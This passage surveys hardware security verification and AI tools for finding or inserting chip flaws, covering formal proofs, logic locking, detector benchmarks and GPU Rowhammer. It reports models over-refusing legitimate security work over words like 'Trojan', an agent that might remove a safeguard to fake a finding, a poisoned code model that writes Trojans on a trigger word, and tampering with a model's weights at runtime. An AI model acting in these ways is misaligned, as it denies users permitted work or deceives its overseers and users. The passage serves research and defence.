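Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*. Two runs of the design with the same public inputs but different secrets must produce the same outputs. For a circuit without memory, with public input p, key k and output f(p, k), this means that f(p, k) = f(p, k′) for every p and every pair of keys k and k′. For a circuit with memory, the outputs must match on every clock tick.

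The engineer also has to decide which outputs to include. Encrypted data leaving an encryption block depends on the key by design, so including it would make the property fail even on a correct circuit. Checking the registers that software can read makes more sense. When Paria and colleagues ran this kind of check on a contest version of OpenTitan, they found a path by which software could read parts of an AES key.

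One way to check the property is to build a circuit with two copies of the design. Both receive the same public inputs, but their keys can differ. An added "mismatch wire" carries a 1 whenever the two outputs differ, and the software checks whether that wire can ever carry a 1.

Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, use a small example that shows how the proof works. In a slightly simplified version, a selector bit decides whether a register loads the key or some public data, and the register feeds the output. Other logic always holds the selector at 0, which selects the public data. The software looks for a statement about the two copies that passes three checks:

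1. It is true when the chip starts.
2. If it is true on one tick, it is true on the next, whatever the inputs.
3. Whenever it is true, the mismatch wire carries a 0.

The statement "both selectors are 0 and both registers hold the same value" passes all three, provided the registers start out equal. On each tick, both copies load the same public data, so their registers stay equal. The property therefore holds for as long as the chip runs.

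Suppose a saboteur adds gates that set the selector to 1 when a particular 64-bit value arrives. The statement fails the second check. The software works back from the mismatch to the inputs that cause it, and it can find the value almost immediately because the gates compare the input with a fixed value. Random testing would take 585,000 years on average. The saboteur could make the search harder by having the gates compare a hash of the input instead, because the software would then have to work backwards through the hash. But hashing would take many more gates, which might be easier to notice.

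### Where a proof stops

A circuit with n one-bit storage elements has up to 2^n possible states, so each extra element can double the number. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls this the state explosion problem. Modern tools rule out large groups of states together instead of visiting them one at a time. How well this works depends on the circuit.

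Tan and colleagues tested their method on ten open-source designs, with a limit of one hour each, to try to prove that secret data does not affect how long an operation takes. They proved this for eight designs, including a processor called Rocket, in about two seconds. The two-copy circuit for Rocket had about 124,000 gates. The method failed on a floating-point multiplier with only about 18,000 gates, where the best proof after an hour covered just the first 15 clock ticks.

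A proof that covers only a fixed number of ticks is called a bounded proof, and *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) notes that it is weaker than a complete one. At a billion ticks a second, 15 ticks last 15 billionths of a second, and a proof covering only those ticks would miss a Trojan that counted to 16 before acting. The method in *SecIC3* still sped up the eight successful proofs by between 2 and 49 times, partly by reusing results about one copy of the design for the other. But Tan and colleagues write that formal security verification doesn't yet scale to real-world designs.

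Engineers can also use taint tracking, which needs only one copy. They add a marker bit to each signal, mark the key, and see whether the mark can reach an output. The method never misses a real flow in the runs it examines, but it can raise false alarms. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so combining a key bit with a public 0 always gives 0, yet a crude tracker marks the output as secret. More careful tracking made simulation about 144 times slower on the largest processor that Fan and colleagues tried. Their own method, which adds precision only where it's needed, cut the average slowdown across several processors from about 35 times to 1.8. Taint tracking in simulation still covers only the runs that engineers try.

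Even a complete proof depends on its assumptions and on its model of the hardware. Tan and colleagues proved the timing property for another processor, Sodor, but only for programs without branch instructions. Branches take varying amounts of time, so the proof doesn't cover software that uses them. A proof about RTL also doesn't cover power use, which the RTL doesn't describe, or a gate that someone swaps at the factory.

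A proof also doesn't cover properties that nobody wrote down, such as the one needed to catch the password checker's 480 zeros. The specification can be wrong as well. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) describes a flaw in the specification of a family of programmable chips made by Xilinx, so checking the design against that specification would not have been enough to find it. Engineers could have found it by checking that decrypted configuration data never reaches a configuration register, but someone would have had to think of that property first.

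### What an AI system can contribute

Besides drafting properties, an LLM could suggest helper assertions, which are intermediate statements, such as "both selectors are 0", that make a proof easier to find. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026), AI agents write them to turn bounded proofs into complete ones. Mistakes are fairly harmless because the software has to prove each helper before relying on it. A bad helper wastes computing time but can't make a false property pass.

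A badly written main property is more dangerous. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists vacuous proofs among the common problems with LLM-written properties. For example, a property might require the key register to read as zero if the chip is locked and debug mode is on. If debug mode can never be on while the chip is locked, the property passes vacuously, whatever the register contains. Software can catch this by testing whether the "if" part can ever happen. It is much harder to check whether a list of properties covers everything the company cares about. Engineers can plant flaws and see whether the properties catch them, but that only tests for flaws they have thought of.

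AI can also help choose tests. Paria and colleagues gave an LLM a list of the parts of the design that their fuzzing hadn't reached and had it write tests and properties for those parts. A poor suggestion only wastes a test run.

When a proof fails, the software produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. The counterexample may involve thousands of signals over many clock cycles, though only a few of those signals matter. An LLM could point to the likely cause and propose a repair. If the repair is wrong, the engineer will usually find out by running the proof again.

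*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the LLM proposes and a formal tool decides. Formal tools can have bugs too, so it helps to check their results with a separate program. The field's main competition requires these tools to supply evidence that others can check, according to *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026). For a counterexample, the checker can replay the inputs in simulation. For proofs, *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) presents a certificate that an independent program can validate. In the selector example, the statement about the two copies could serve as the certificate, which takes a search to find but only the three checks to confirm.

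In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated. The most common uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, which are mostly jobs where engineers can catch a mistake by running the design again.

### When most alarms are false

Some AI tools estimate whether a module contains a Trojan without proving it. Suppose such a detector catches 95% of Trojans and has a 5% false alarm rate, and one module in 1,000 is infected. Out of 100,000 modules, 100 contain a Trojan, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean modules. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are real.

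The result depends heavily on how common Trojans are:

| Share of modules infected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

When a researcher tests the detector on equal numbers of clean and infected designs, about 95% of its alarms will be correct. But if only one in 1,000 modules is infected, a company using the detector may have to investigate more than 50 alarms for every Trojan it finds. At one working day per alarm, an engineer would need about 20 years to investigate 5,090 alarms. Nobody knows the true share of infected modules, and one in 1,000 may well be far too high for a company with careful suppliers.

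The detector is still useful, because a module it passes has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being infected, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test. The company could also run a second detector on the flagged modules. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 27% of the modules that both detectors flagged would be infected. Assuming independence is optimistic, because if both detectors look for rarely used logic, the same harmless error-handling circuit will probably trigger false alarms in both.

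The company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of a single detector's alarms to be real. Catching all the Trojans instead of 95% of them would barely change that share. A formal tool can help investigate the alarms, since a counterexample shows that a suspicious circuit breaks a stated property.

### Hiding the design from the factory

Checks on the RTL and the netlist can't catch a Trojan added at the foundry, because they happen before fabrication. Designers can make such tampering and copying harder by hiding part of the design from the foundry.

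In logic locking, designers add gates that work properly only with a secret key, which the chip receives after manufacture. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) gives a basic example in which each added gate flips a signal or leaves it unchanged, depending on a key bit. If the password checker's match wire had such a gate, the foundry could not easily tell whether a 1 means "match" or "no match". With 128 of these gates, there are 2^128 possible keys, far too many to try.

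An attacker may not have to try every key. Software that solves logic problems can find inputs for which a working chip's output rules out many wrong keys at once, so a long key is no longer good evidence of security. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) calls the first attack of this kind a "watershed moment" because it defeated existing schemes and its code was free to use.

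*Late Breaking Results* (2024) sorts the defences into two groups. Some schemes force the attacker to ask more questions, and others make each question harder to work out. Forcing more questions has a drawback. If each answer rules out only a few wrong keys, a typical wrong key gives wrong outputs for only a few inputs, so a pirated chip with the wrong key may work almost normally.

Other attacks don't need a working chip, because they look for traces that the added gates leave in the netlist. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, write that researchers have successfully challenged most locking schemes, and that attacks of this type now dominate. Their own scheme encrypts the list of gate types and adds a circuit that corrects the outputs. They report that it resists attacks better than earlier schemes, but they tested it only against attacks that work without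 a working chip.

Redaction replaces part of the design with programmable blocks, and the owner later loads the missing function as a string of configuration bits called a bitstream. A small block with four inputs stores 16 bits and can perform any of 65,536 functions, so its layout alone doesn't show which one the designer wants.

Someone with a library of known designs may still be able to work out the redacted part's function by comparing the surrounding wiring with those designs. *CIPHR* (Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia, April 2026) tries to prevent this by randomising the redacted part. The software varies the size of the blocks, reorders their inputs, and adds dummy connections and storage elements. Different redacted versions of the same circuit should then look no more alike than versions of different circuits. In tests with a library-based attack, a rival method's versions were 10 to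 20 times more similar to one another than CIPHR's. However, the team had no access to the rival's software and imitated it with an open-source tool.

CIPHR also makes circuits much larger. In tests on six circuits, it added an average of 5.85 to 9.22 times the original area, depending on the settings. The team redacted each circuit completely, which a company would rarely do. At the same rates, redacting 1% of a chip would add roughly 6% to 9% to its area, which might be acceptable for a block that protects the keys.

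CIPHR is meant to counter attacks based on a design's structure. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test it against solver-based attacks. They rely on earlier work showing that redaction resists them, and leave new tests for later. They also note that making the bitstream much longer doesn't make these attacks proportionally harder. In *NuRedact*, Das, Azar and Kamali (2026) tested their redaction method against several solver-based attacks and reported better resistance. They also shrank the programmable area by up to nine times relative to standard layouts, mostly by removing parts that the hidden function doesn't use.

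Both methods assume that the bitstream stays secret, but *The Unpatchable Silicon* describes a Xilinx flaw that let researchers completely break the chips' bitstream encryption. Both also assume that the designer is honest. If a saboteur has already put a Trojan in the RTL, redaction could even help hide it from anyone who inspects the finished chip.

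## Experiments on AI that finds or creates hardware flaws

A company considering an AI detector needs to know how many flaws the detector misses and how many of its reports are wrong. Researchers measure this by running a detector on designs with known flaws, or by asking a design's maintainers to check each report. They have also tested whether AI writes secure chip code and whether it can add flaws to a design on request.

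### Finding flaws in single blocks

*SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on blocks from eight open-source hardware projects, including OpenTitan. AI agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol planted 413 flaws in 270 blocks. The researchers kept a flaw only if simulation showed that the altered block broke a security requirement the original met, and that nothing unrelated had stopped working. The test cases averaged about 3,800 lines of code in 17 files.

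Each model had to say whether a block was flawed, name the type of weakness, point to the faulty lines and write a repair, which the researchers tested in simulation. In a separate test, they gave the models the location and type of the flaw and asked only for the repair. These are the results for six of the nine models:

| Model | Detection rate | Flaws repaired unaided | Flaws repaired when told location and type |
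|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 30% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83% | 33% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79% | 75% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 61% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 67% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 40% | 97% |

The detection rate covers both the 413 flawed designs and the 270 originals, and Peng and colleagues give no separate false alarm rate. If the detection rate is the share of all 683 verdicts that were correct, a program that called every design flawed would score 60%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91% when it also had access to a catalogue of hardware weaknesses. Under the same assumption, it made about 62 mistakes, so its false alarm rate was at most 23% and may have been much lower.

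When the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 that a block was flawed but not where, about 17% of the lines it named were actually flawed, compared with 64% for GPT-6 Astra. All six models in the table repaired many more flaws when given each flaw's location and type, so diagnosing a flaw seems harder than repairing it. Every model wrote some repairs that passed the functional tests but left the flaw in place.

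### Giving AI the engineers' tools

Before current LLMs, researchers mostly used language models for one step of the work. *NSPG*, for example, extracted 326 security requirements from 1,723 sentences of OpenTitan documentation and helped identify eight flaws from HACK@DAC 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025). Newer systems read the documentation and then check the code.

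*MARVEL* (Collini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of seven agents, all running on GPT-5, that looks for security flaws in hardware designs. A supervising agent reads the documentation, lists the security requirements and assigns checks to the other six. Three of those use conventional tools: a formal verification tool, a simulator, and a linter, which checks code against a list of rules without running it. The other three look for known types of weakness, lines that resemble a flaw already found, and lines that look out of place.

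The researchers ran MARVEL on 12 blocks of the altered OpenTitan design from HackTheSilicon's 2025 event at DATE. The blocks contained 39 planted flaws. Two of the researchers checked each of MARVEL's 51 reports and counted 19 real flaws, 14 warnings that were relevant but not exploitable, and 18 false reports. MARVEL found about half of the planted flaws. Collini and colleagues give its precision, the share of reports that are correct, as 51%, but they exclude the warnings. With the warnings included, 37% of the reports were real flaws.

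Three of the 12 blocks had no planted flaws, and MARVEL made at least one false report about each, although three blocks are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate reliably. A run took 18 to 53 minutes and cost about $3, so an engineer could still save time by using MARVEL to decide where to look first.

Conventional tools settled 15 of the 19 real finds (10 by the linter, four by the simulator and one by the formal tool). Agents contributed to false reports 27 times, and 19 of those contributions came from the agents that looked for odd lines and known weaknesses, though these agents also often helped with real finds. A single GPT-5 agent with access to all the tools did no better than MARVEL on any block. In two of the three blocks the researchers used to compare models, GPT-5 found twice as many flaws as GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

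### From a suspicion to a confirmed flaw

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe a system that does more to check its own suspicions. They designed it mainly for the firmware of roots of trust, but it can also examine RTL. One of their examples comes from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Other parts of the chip send Caliptra commands through a mailbox, and its firmware accepted some of them without checking the sender's privileges. An early prototype of Mjolnir found this flaw, which Caliptra's developers have since fixed. The current version would handle a similar suspicion like this:

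1. **Read the project.** An "expert" agent reads the documentation and build files. It summarises how the device starts up, which inputs it trusts, and which strange-looking code is deliberate. For example, OpenTitan's code represents "true" and "false" by two numbers that differ in eight bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn one into the other. The later agents receive this summary and a short threat model, which lists what needs protecting and the main threats.
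2. **Form a suspicion.** A separate agent audits each file. It can search the rest of the code and put questions to the expert. It might notice that one command checks the sender's privileges and a similar command doesn't.
3. **Merge duplicates.** If several auditors report the same underlying problem, another agent combines their reports.
4. **Look for reasons to reject it.** A reviewing agent searches for a safeguard that the auditor missed, such as a privilege check earlier in the process. It has to assume that any code it can't find is safe. It can call a flaw exploitable only if it can build a step-by-step argument from the actual code.
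5. **Run a test.** Another agent writes a test for the project's own test system. Here, the test might send the command from an unprivileged sender and check whether the firmware carries it out. For RTL, the agent simulates the module in question.
6. **Check the test for cheating.** An ordinary program confirms that the agent ran something and changed only test files. Otherwise, an agent could remove a safeguard and then "discover" that it was missing.
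7. **Confirm or drop the finding.** The reviewing agent reads the test and its output. It rejects a test that replaces the code under suspicion or would pass whether or not the flaw existed. It drops the finding if the attempt has uncovered a safeguard. If the test fails for another reason, such as needing real hardware, the finding stays open as unverified.

An average Mjolnir run with Gemini 3.8 Flash on the part of Caliptra's firmware that handles mailbox commands began with 30 suspicions and ended with nine findings, about seven of which had a working test. In the three runs that Caliptra's maintainers checked, all 24 findings counted as real. The researchers also tried four simpler set-ups, in which one agent with the same model searched the code without review or tests. Between 67% and 79% of the checked reports from these set-ups were real. Mjolnir's precision fell to 76% without its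 threat model and to 80% without its expert agent.

Three maintainers checked the reports without knowing which system had produced them. When more than one maintainer checked the same report, they agreed only about half the time, which was no better than chance. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, and less to whether a required safeguard was missing. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves, and six of the 24 confirmed findings depend on their rulings. Mjolnir still looks better if the disputed reports are left out, with 18 correct findings out of 18 compared with 82% precision for the best simple agent, but the numbers are small.

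To measure how many flaws Mjolnir misses, the team ran it on an older release of Caliptra with 34 known flaws. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it found 10, while the best simple agent found seven. With Gemini 4 Argon, it found 17 to the best simple agent's 12. With Flash, the auditors had spotted 18 of the flaws, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight of them. These errors seem to result from the reviewer's skepticism, although with Argon it dismissed only two of 19. Repeating a scan also helps, since 16 of the 25 problems that Mjolnir reported over five runs on the newer firmware turned up in only one run.

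Mjolnir's extra steps are expensive. A run on the newer firmware cost about $180 with Flash, compared with $3.50 to $4.60 for the simple agents. Argon costs more per word than Flash, but a run with Argon cost only $31 because it read much less text.

The team looked for new flaws in six projects. Only one was RTL, the 23,500-line top level of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. Mjolnir reported five flaws there and reproduced them all in simulation, and the maintainers confirmed them. The researchers didn't run the simple agents on it, so a simpler system might have found the same flaws. The result also matters for SecRTL-Bench, which treats original OpenTitan blocks as clean. If some of those blocks contain undiscovered flaws, a few of the models' reports counted as false alarms may have been correct.

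Across all six projects, maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown flaws. The number of distinct flaws is probably lower, because the total counts a flaw again each time another run found it.

### Detectors trained on examples

Some researchers train a detector on examples instead of asking a general model to reason about the code. *SV-LLM* (2025) includes an open-source LLM further trained to recognise RTL flaws. Collini and colleagues criticise SV-LLM's developers for not releasing the system or its dataset, which makes its results hard for others to check.

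*TrojanLoC* (2025) is designed to detect only Trojans. It introduces a dataset of more than 17,000 designs with four main families of Trojan. An LLM trained on RTL converts each module and line into a list of numbers, which a simpler program classifies. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri report in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) that it scored 99% for spotting infected modules. This is an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of Trojans found, so it doesn't show what the false alarm rate would be at a company where Trojans are rare. It also doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new family of Trojan. Knechtel and colleagues report that AI-written Trojans in *TrojanGYM* (2026) evaded a different kind of AI detector in 83% of cases.

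### Chip code that works but isn't secure

Suppose an engineer asks an LLM to write the password checker from a specification that requires only that the right password open the port. The LLM's circuit might meet this requirement but leave the last password in a storage element, where the next user could read it. Functional tests wouldn't catch the problem, because the specification doesn't require the circuit to erase the password.

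In *HardSecBench*, Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 924 tasks like this, some in Verilog and some in C for firmware. The models saw only the functional requirements, but the researchers ran the code to check it against a hidden list of security requirements as well. On the first attempt, the models met between 74% and 94% of the functional requirements but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements. After an AI assistant helped the models correct functional mistakes, the functional scores rose to between 93% and 98%, but the security scores were still only 37% to 46%.

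Models that were better at programming did not necessarily meet more security requirements. On SWE-bench, a standard test of repairing software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 21%. Yet with the assistant's help, they met 43% and 44% of the security requirements. Even simple reminders about security improved the results, which suggests that the models were often able to add the protections but didn't do so unprompted.

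AI agents running on Gemini 3 Pro wrote the study's tasks and tests, which may have given that model a slight advantage. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest security score on the first attempt. Experts checked a random sample of 100 tasks and found that they largely met the researchers' standards.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, used real designs instead. They took 98 modules from four open-source projects and wrote each task in four hardware languages. Three engineers reviewed every task. The security tests covered five types of weakness, such as leftover secrets and registers that the wrong software can reach. The team tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with three kinds of prompt. Averaged across the models, the shares of designs that passed were:

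| Prompt | Functional tests | Security tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification only | 76% | 23% | 19% |
| Model must analyse security first | 63% | 54% | 46% |
| Model also receives a description of the relevant weakness | 60% | 59% | 50% |

The models wrote secure code more than twice as often when the prompt mentioned security, but they also broke the circuit's normal functions more often. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce these failures with a program that compares the specification with a library of weaknesses and lists the specific protections missing. The model first writes a working circuit and then adds those protections. With this method, 62% of the designs passed both sets of tests, compared with 50% to 51% for two earlier methods. The team had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so they might do better in normal use.

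Leaving security out of the specification resembles real practice. OpenTitan's developers list 283 protections in configuration files, and none of them appears only in the functional description. A human designer who received just that description might miss many of them too. The results show that a company shouldn't expect an LLM to supply security requirements that nobody gave it. But neither Chen's team nor Yang's had engineers do the same tasks, so their experiments don't establish that AI writes less secure code than people do.

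An LLM can also write insecure code if someone has tampered with its training data. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment called *RTL-Breaker*, in which researchers added misleading examples to the data. The resulting model behaved normally unless a prompt contained a chosen word, in which case it wrote a Trojan or an inferior circuit, such as a slow adder in place of a fast one. This could affect companies that train models on public code without checking it. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that research on defences lags behind research on attacks. One possible defence is "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to remove unwanted material. Knechtel and colleagues report that it can undo such tampering while preserving most of the model's coding ability.

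### Adding flaws on request

By April 2025, researchers had tested whether LLMs could insert Trojans into processors, as *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* describes. A main difficulty was that a processor's code was too long for the models to read at once, so they had to work out which modules mattered.

SecRTL-Bench shows that newer models can add flaws on a larger scale. Peng and colleagues began with 707 blocks and configurations, and their agents produced at least one flaw that passed every check in 270 blocks. The researchers don't say how many attempts this took, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. The agents also had a lot of help, since they could run simulations and another agent explained what had gone wrong after a failure.

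Knechtel and colleagues also discuss *Lowering the Bar*, a study of a global contest to attack hardware with AI. Entrants with very little hardware expertise used AI agents to find weaknesses and insert serious Trojans. The study would be stronger evidence of what AI adds if similar beginners had attempted the same tasks without AI.

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, but the refusals are inconsistent. MacDonald and colleagues recorded only 11 refusals in 34 runs that involved finding flaws, and most of those runs also involved demonstrating them. In their early experiments, models often refused to create new flaws. Peng and colleagues nevertheless created hundreds of flaws with GPT-6.1-Sol. *HarmChip* is a set of tests covering 120 hardware threats. According to Knechtel and colleagues, models in these tests refused legitimate security work because it mentioned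 words such as "Trojan", but complied with harmful requests in more innocent language.

### Designs the models may have seen

As with old contest designs, a model's training data may include a benchmark's designs and answers. In *Agentic on Cybersecurity and LLM-Aided EDA* (2026), Shafique, Karri and Shao summarise what they call the first systematic study of this problem for hardware code. The study examined VerilogEval and RTLLM, two common code-writing tests. Knechtel and colleagues report that it found contamination rates near 100% for VerilogEval in most commercial models. The evidence is indirect, because one measure is how easily a model predicts a test's text, and models can easily predict simple code they have never seen.

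A model that has memorized the original design may find flaws by detecting what someone has changed, even if its training data didn't include the answers. Collini and colleagues argue that leaked data had little effect on MARVEL, because neither the contest design nor its list of flaws is public. But GPT-5's training data may well have included the original OpenTitan code.

The rewriting experiment by Rostami and colleagues, which included flaws from the same 2025 DATE event, suggests that this matters. One of the detectors that could look up the original code also had descriptions of known weaknesses. After the fullest rewriting, it found 49% of the flaws, down from 77%, and only 15% of its reports were correct, down from 69%. MARVEL relies more on conventional tools, so its results might worsen less on rewritten code, but Collini and colleagues didn't test this. Peng and colleagues didn't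 test on rewritten code either, although all of their original blocks come from public projects.

Mjolnir's test on known flaws deals more convincingly with the possibility that the models remembered the answers from training. Caliptra's developers fixed all 34 flaws after the training cutoff dates of both Gemini models. The models may have seen the code, but it still contained the flaws, so remembering it wouldn't have revealed what was wrong. The agents had no access to the internet or to later versions of the code. Cutoff dates are approximate, but the simple agents used the same models and would have benefited equally from any leak.

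Contamination would probably have made the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment look safer than they are. The original modules are public and contain the required protections, so a model that had memorized them could have reproduced those protections. Most of the designs still failed the security tests.

### From small blocks to whole chips

The modules in Yang and colleagues' test had to run in simulation without the rest of the chip. SecRTL-Bench has larger cases, up to about 47,000 lines, but the results don't show how performance changes with size.

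MARVEL found all nine flaws in the four flawed blocks with fewer than 5,300 lines of code, but only 10 of 30 in the five larger ones. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the larger blocks also had more flaws each and MARVEL may have stopped looking after finding a few. Collini and colleagues expect their results to apply to other designs because they didn't adapt MARVEL to OpenTitan. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that it works only on OpenTitan, but it doesn't address the weaker results on larger blocks.

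A detector that examines only one part of a chip can also miss safeguards elsewhere. Simple agents that read one Caliptra file at a time produced the most reports, but about a quarter of those reviewed were false, often because the check reported as missing was in another file. Mjolnir can search other files, but it made a similar mistake when it reported a flaw in Caliptra's firmware and demonstrated it with a stand-in for the hardware. The maintainers rejected the report because the real hardware blocks the kind of access involved.

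A detector that examines one part at a time can also miss flaws that arise from how the parts fit together. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that Mjolnir finds flaws spanning several files only if its agents happen to look up the right code. They suggest having each agent examine a group of related files.

### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find because of how researchers choose them. In SecRTL-Bench, 331 of the 413 flaws involve changing a single line. Flaws that involve several lines or places weren't consistently harder, so the small size of the changes may not matter much. A bigger concern is that the benchmark includes only flaws that the researchers' simulations could trigger and detect. This makes it more reliable but leaves out flaws that would be hard to demonstrate.

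Both kinds of experiment used Gemini 4 Argon. In SecRTL-Bench, it repaired 75% of the planted flaws without being given their locations. In the older Caliptra release, it found only 50% of the natural flaws with Mjolnir and 35% as part of the best simple agent. The comparison is rough because the Caliptra test involved firmware and had 34 flaws spread across 201 files, while each flawed design in SecRTL-Bench was a single block with one flaw.

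With Argon, Mjolnir found all five Caliptra flaws that had received a public security advisory, 12 of the 22 other security bugs, and none of the seven minor improvements, such as erasing secrets from memory. Most of the ten bugs that it missed with both models involved requirements from outside standards or hardware settings that have to survive a reset. A detector can't recognise such a flaw from the faulty lines alone without knowing the standard or how the hardware behaves. To compare planted and existing flaws more fairly, researchers could plant flaws in the same Caliptra release and have one system search for both kinds.

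## Security flaws found in real chips

The developers of Caliptra could fix their firmware with an update. Researchers have also documented many accidental flaws in hardware that customers already own, some of which look quite different from the flaws in contests. The public evidence of deliberate sabotage consists mostly of disputed claims.

### Flipped bits in graphics memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This weakness, called Rowhammer, has affected the memory of ordinary processors for over a decade. In *GPUHammer* (2025), a University of Toronto group reported the first such flips on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the RTX A6000. The group found only about 16 flips per gigabyte, but these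 were enough to damage the accuracy of an AI model stored in the memory.

Nvidia responded in July 2025 with a security notice, in which it pointed out that error correction stopped the attack, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). With error correction on, the GPU stores a check byte for every 16 bytes of data, so it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. At 16 flips per gigabyte, two flips almost never land in the same 16 bytes.

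The Toronto group then found a way to cause far more flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four workstation GPUs, hammering four sections of memory on each. With error correction off, they found:

| GPU | Flipped bits per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
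| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

When error correction is on, two flipped bits crash the GPU. Three flipped bits are worse, because they can look like a single flip of a different bit. The GPU then "corrects" that bit and returns data with four wrong bits, without reporting a serious error.

The team could test this only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers turn on error correction. In about four days of hammering, they caused 94 crashes and one silent corruption. If a cloud server crashed after every hour of running and took 18 minutes to recover, it would be out of action for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one section of memory, a card qualifies for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy, so a dishonest owner could cause the errors deliberately to get a new card.

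Lin and colleagues also used the flips in two ways to take full control of the host computer with error correction on. The preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. The first method used double flips, which are fairly common, but worked only with a memory protection called the IOMMU switched off, as it often is on Ubuntu systems. The second worked with the IOMMU on but needed a triple flip, and the team found only one. It appeared on a card that had shown no triple flips with error correction off, so such rare events are hard to predict from a few days of testing.

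An attacker must be able to run programs on the GPU but needs no special privileges, so the flaw is most serious where strangers share a card or a company runs code it doesn't trust. The team saw no bit flips on the newer GPUs it tested that use the same type of memory, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type in most data-centre GPUs for AI. It tested few cards, so other units of the same models may be more or less vulnerable.

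The team notified Nvidia and the large cloud companies in April 2026. Nvidia asked the team to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. Owners can't repair the memory in cards they already have. According to The Hacker News, the researchers advise owners not to share GPUs between customers, to restrict untrusted programs and to watch the error counters. The counters are an imperfect warning because they largely stop counting after a few thousand corrected errors.

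A flaw like this would be hard to include in a contest like HACK@DAC. Charge leaking between cells causes the flips, but RTL code describes a storage element as keeping its value until the circuit changes it. An AI tool could read every line of the GPU's RTL without finding a mistake that explains the flips, and a formal proof would rely on the same false assumption.

Part of the GPUThor attack resembles a contest flaw, though. After the A6000 detects a double flip, programs on it can keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the system stops them. An engineer could write a property that forbids programs from using data after it fails the check. To test it, the engineer would have to examine the GPU and its driver software together.

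### Tampering with a running AI model

In October 2026, Lyngaas reported for CNN that the security firm Eclypsium had shown that someone who controls certain components of a server can change an AI model while it is running. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

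Companies can check that a model is genuine when they load it, but a sufficiently privileged component can change the model in memory after that check, according to the passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium also warns that a small change might lead a model that writes software to choose unsafe components or weaken security checks, which would be much harder to notice than bad medical advice (Geller, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, 2026).

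Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that the attacker must first get into either the data processing unit, a network processor that can read and write the server's memory, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer through which staff manage the server remotely. Certain protections must also be off. The demonstration therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary chatbot user could carry out the attack, and it is little evidence of how many data centres are exposed.

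Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but says the problem isn't specific to Nvidia. Nvidia's spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as its partner in the demonstration, so the two companies were not really opponents. Both had something to gain from the attention, since Eclypsium sells products for protecting AI servers and Nvidia was announcing a security platform. However, two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible.

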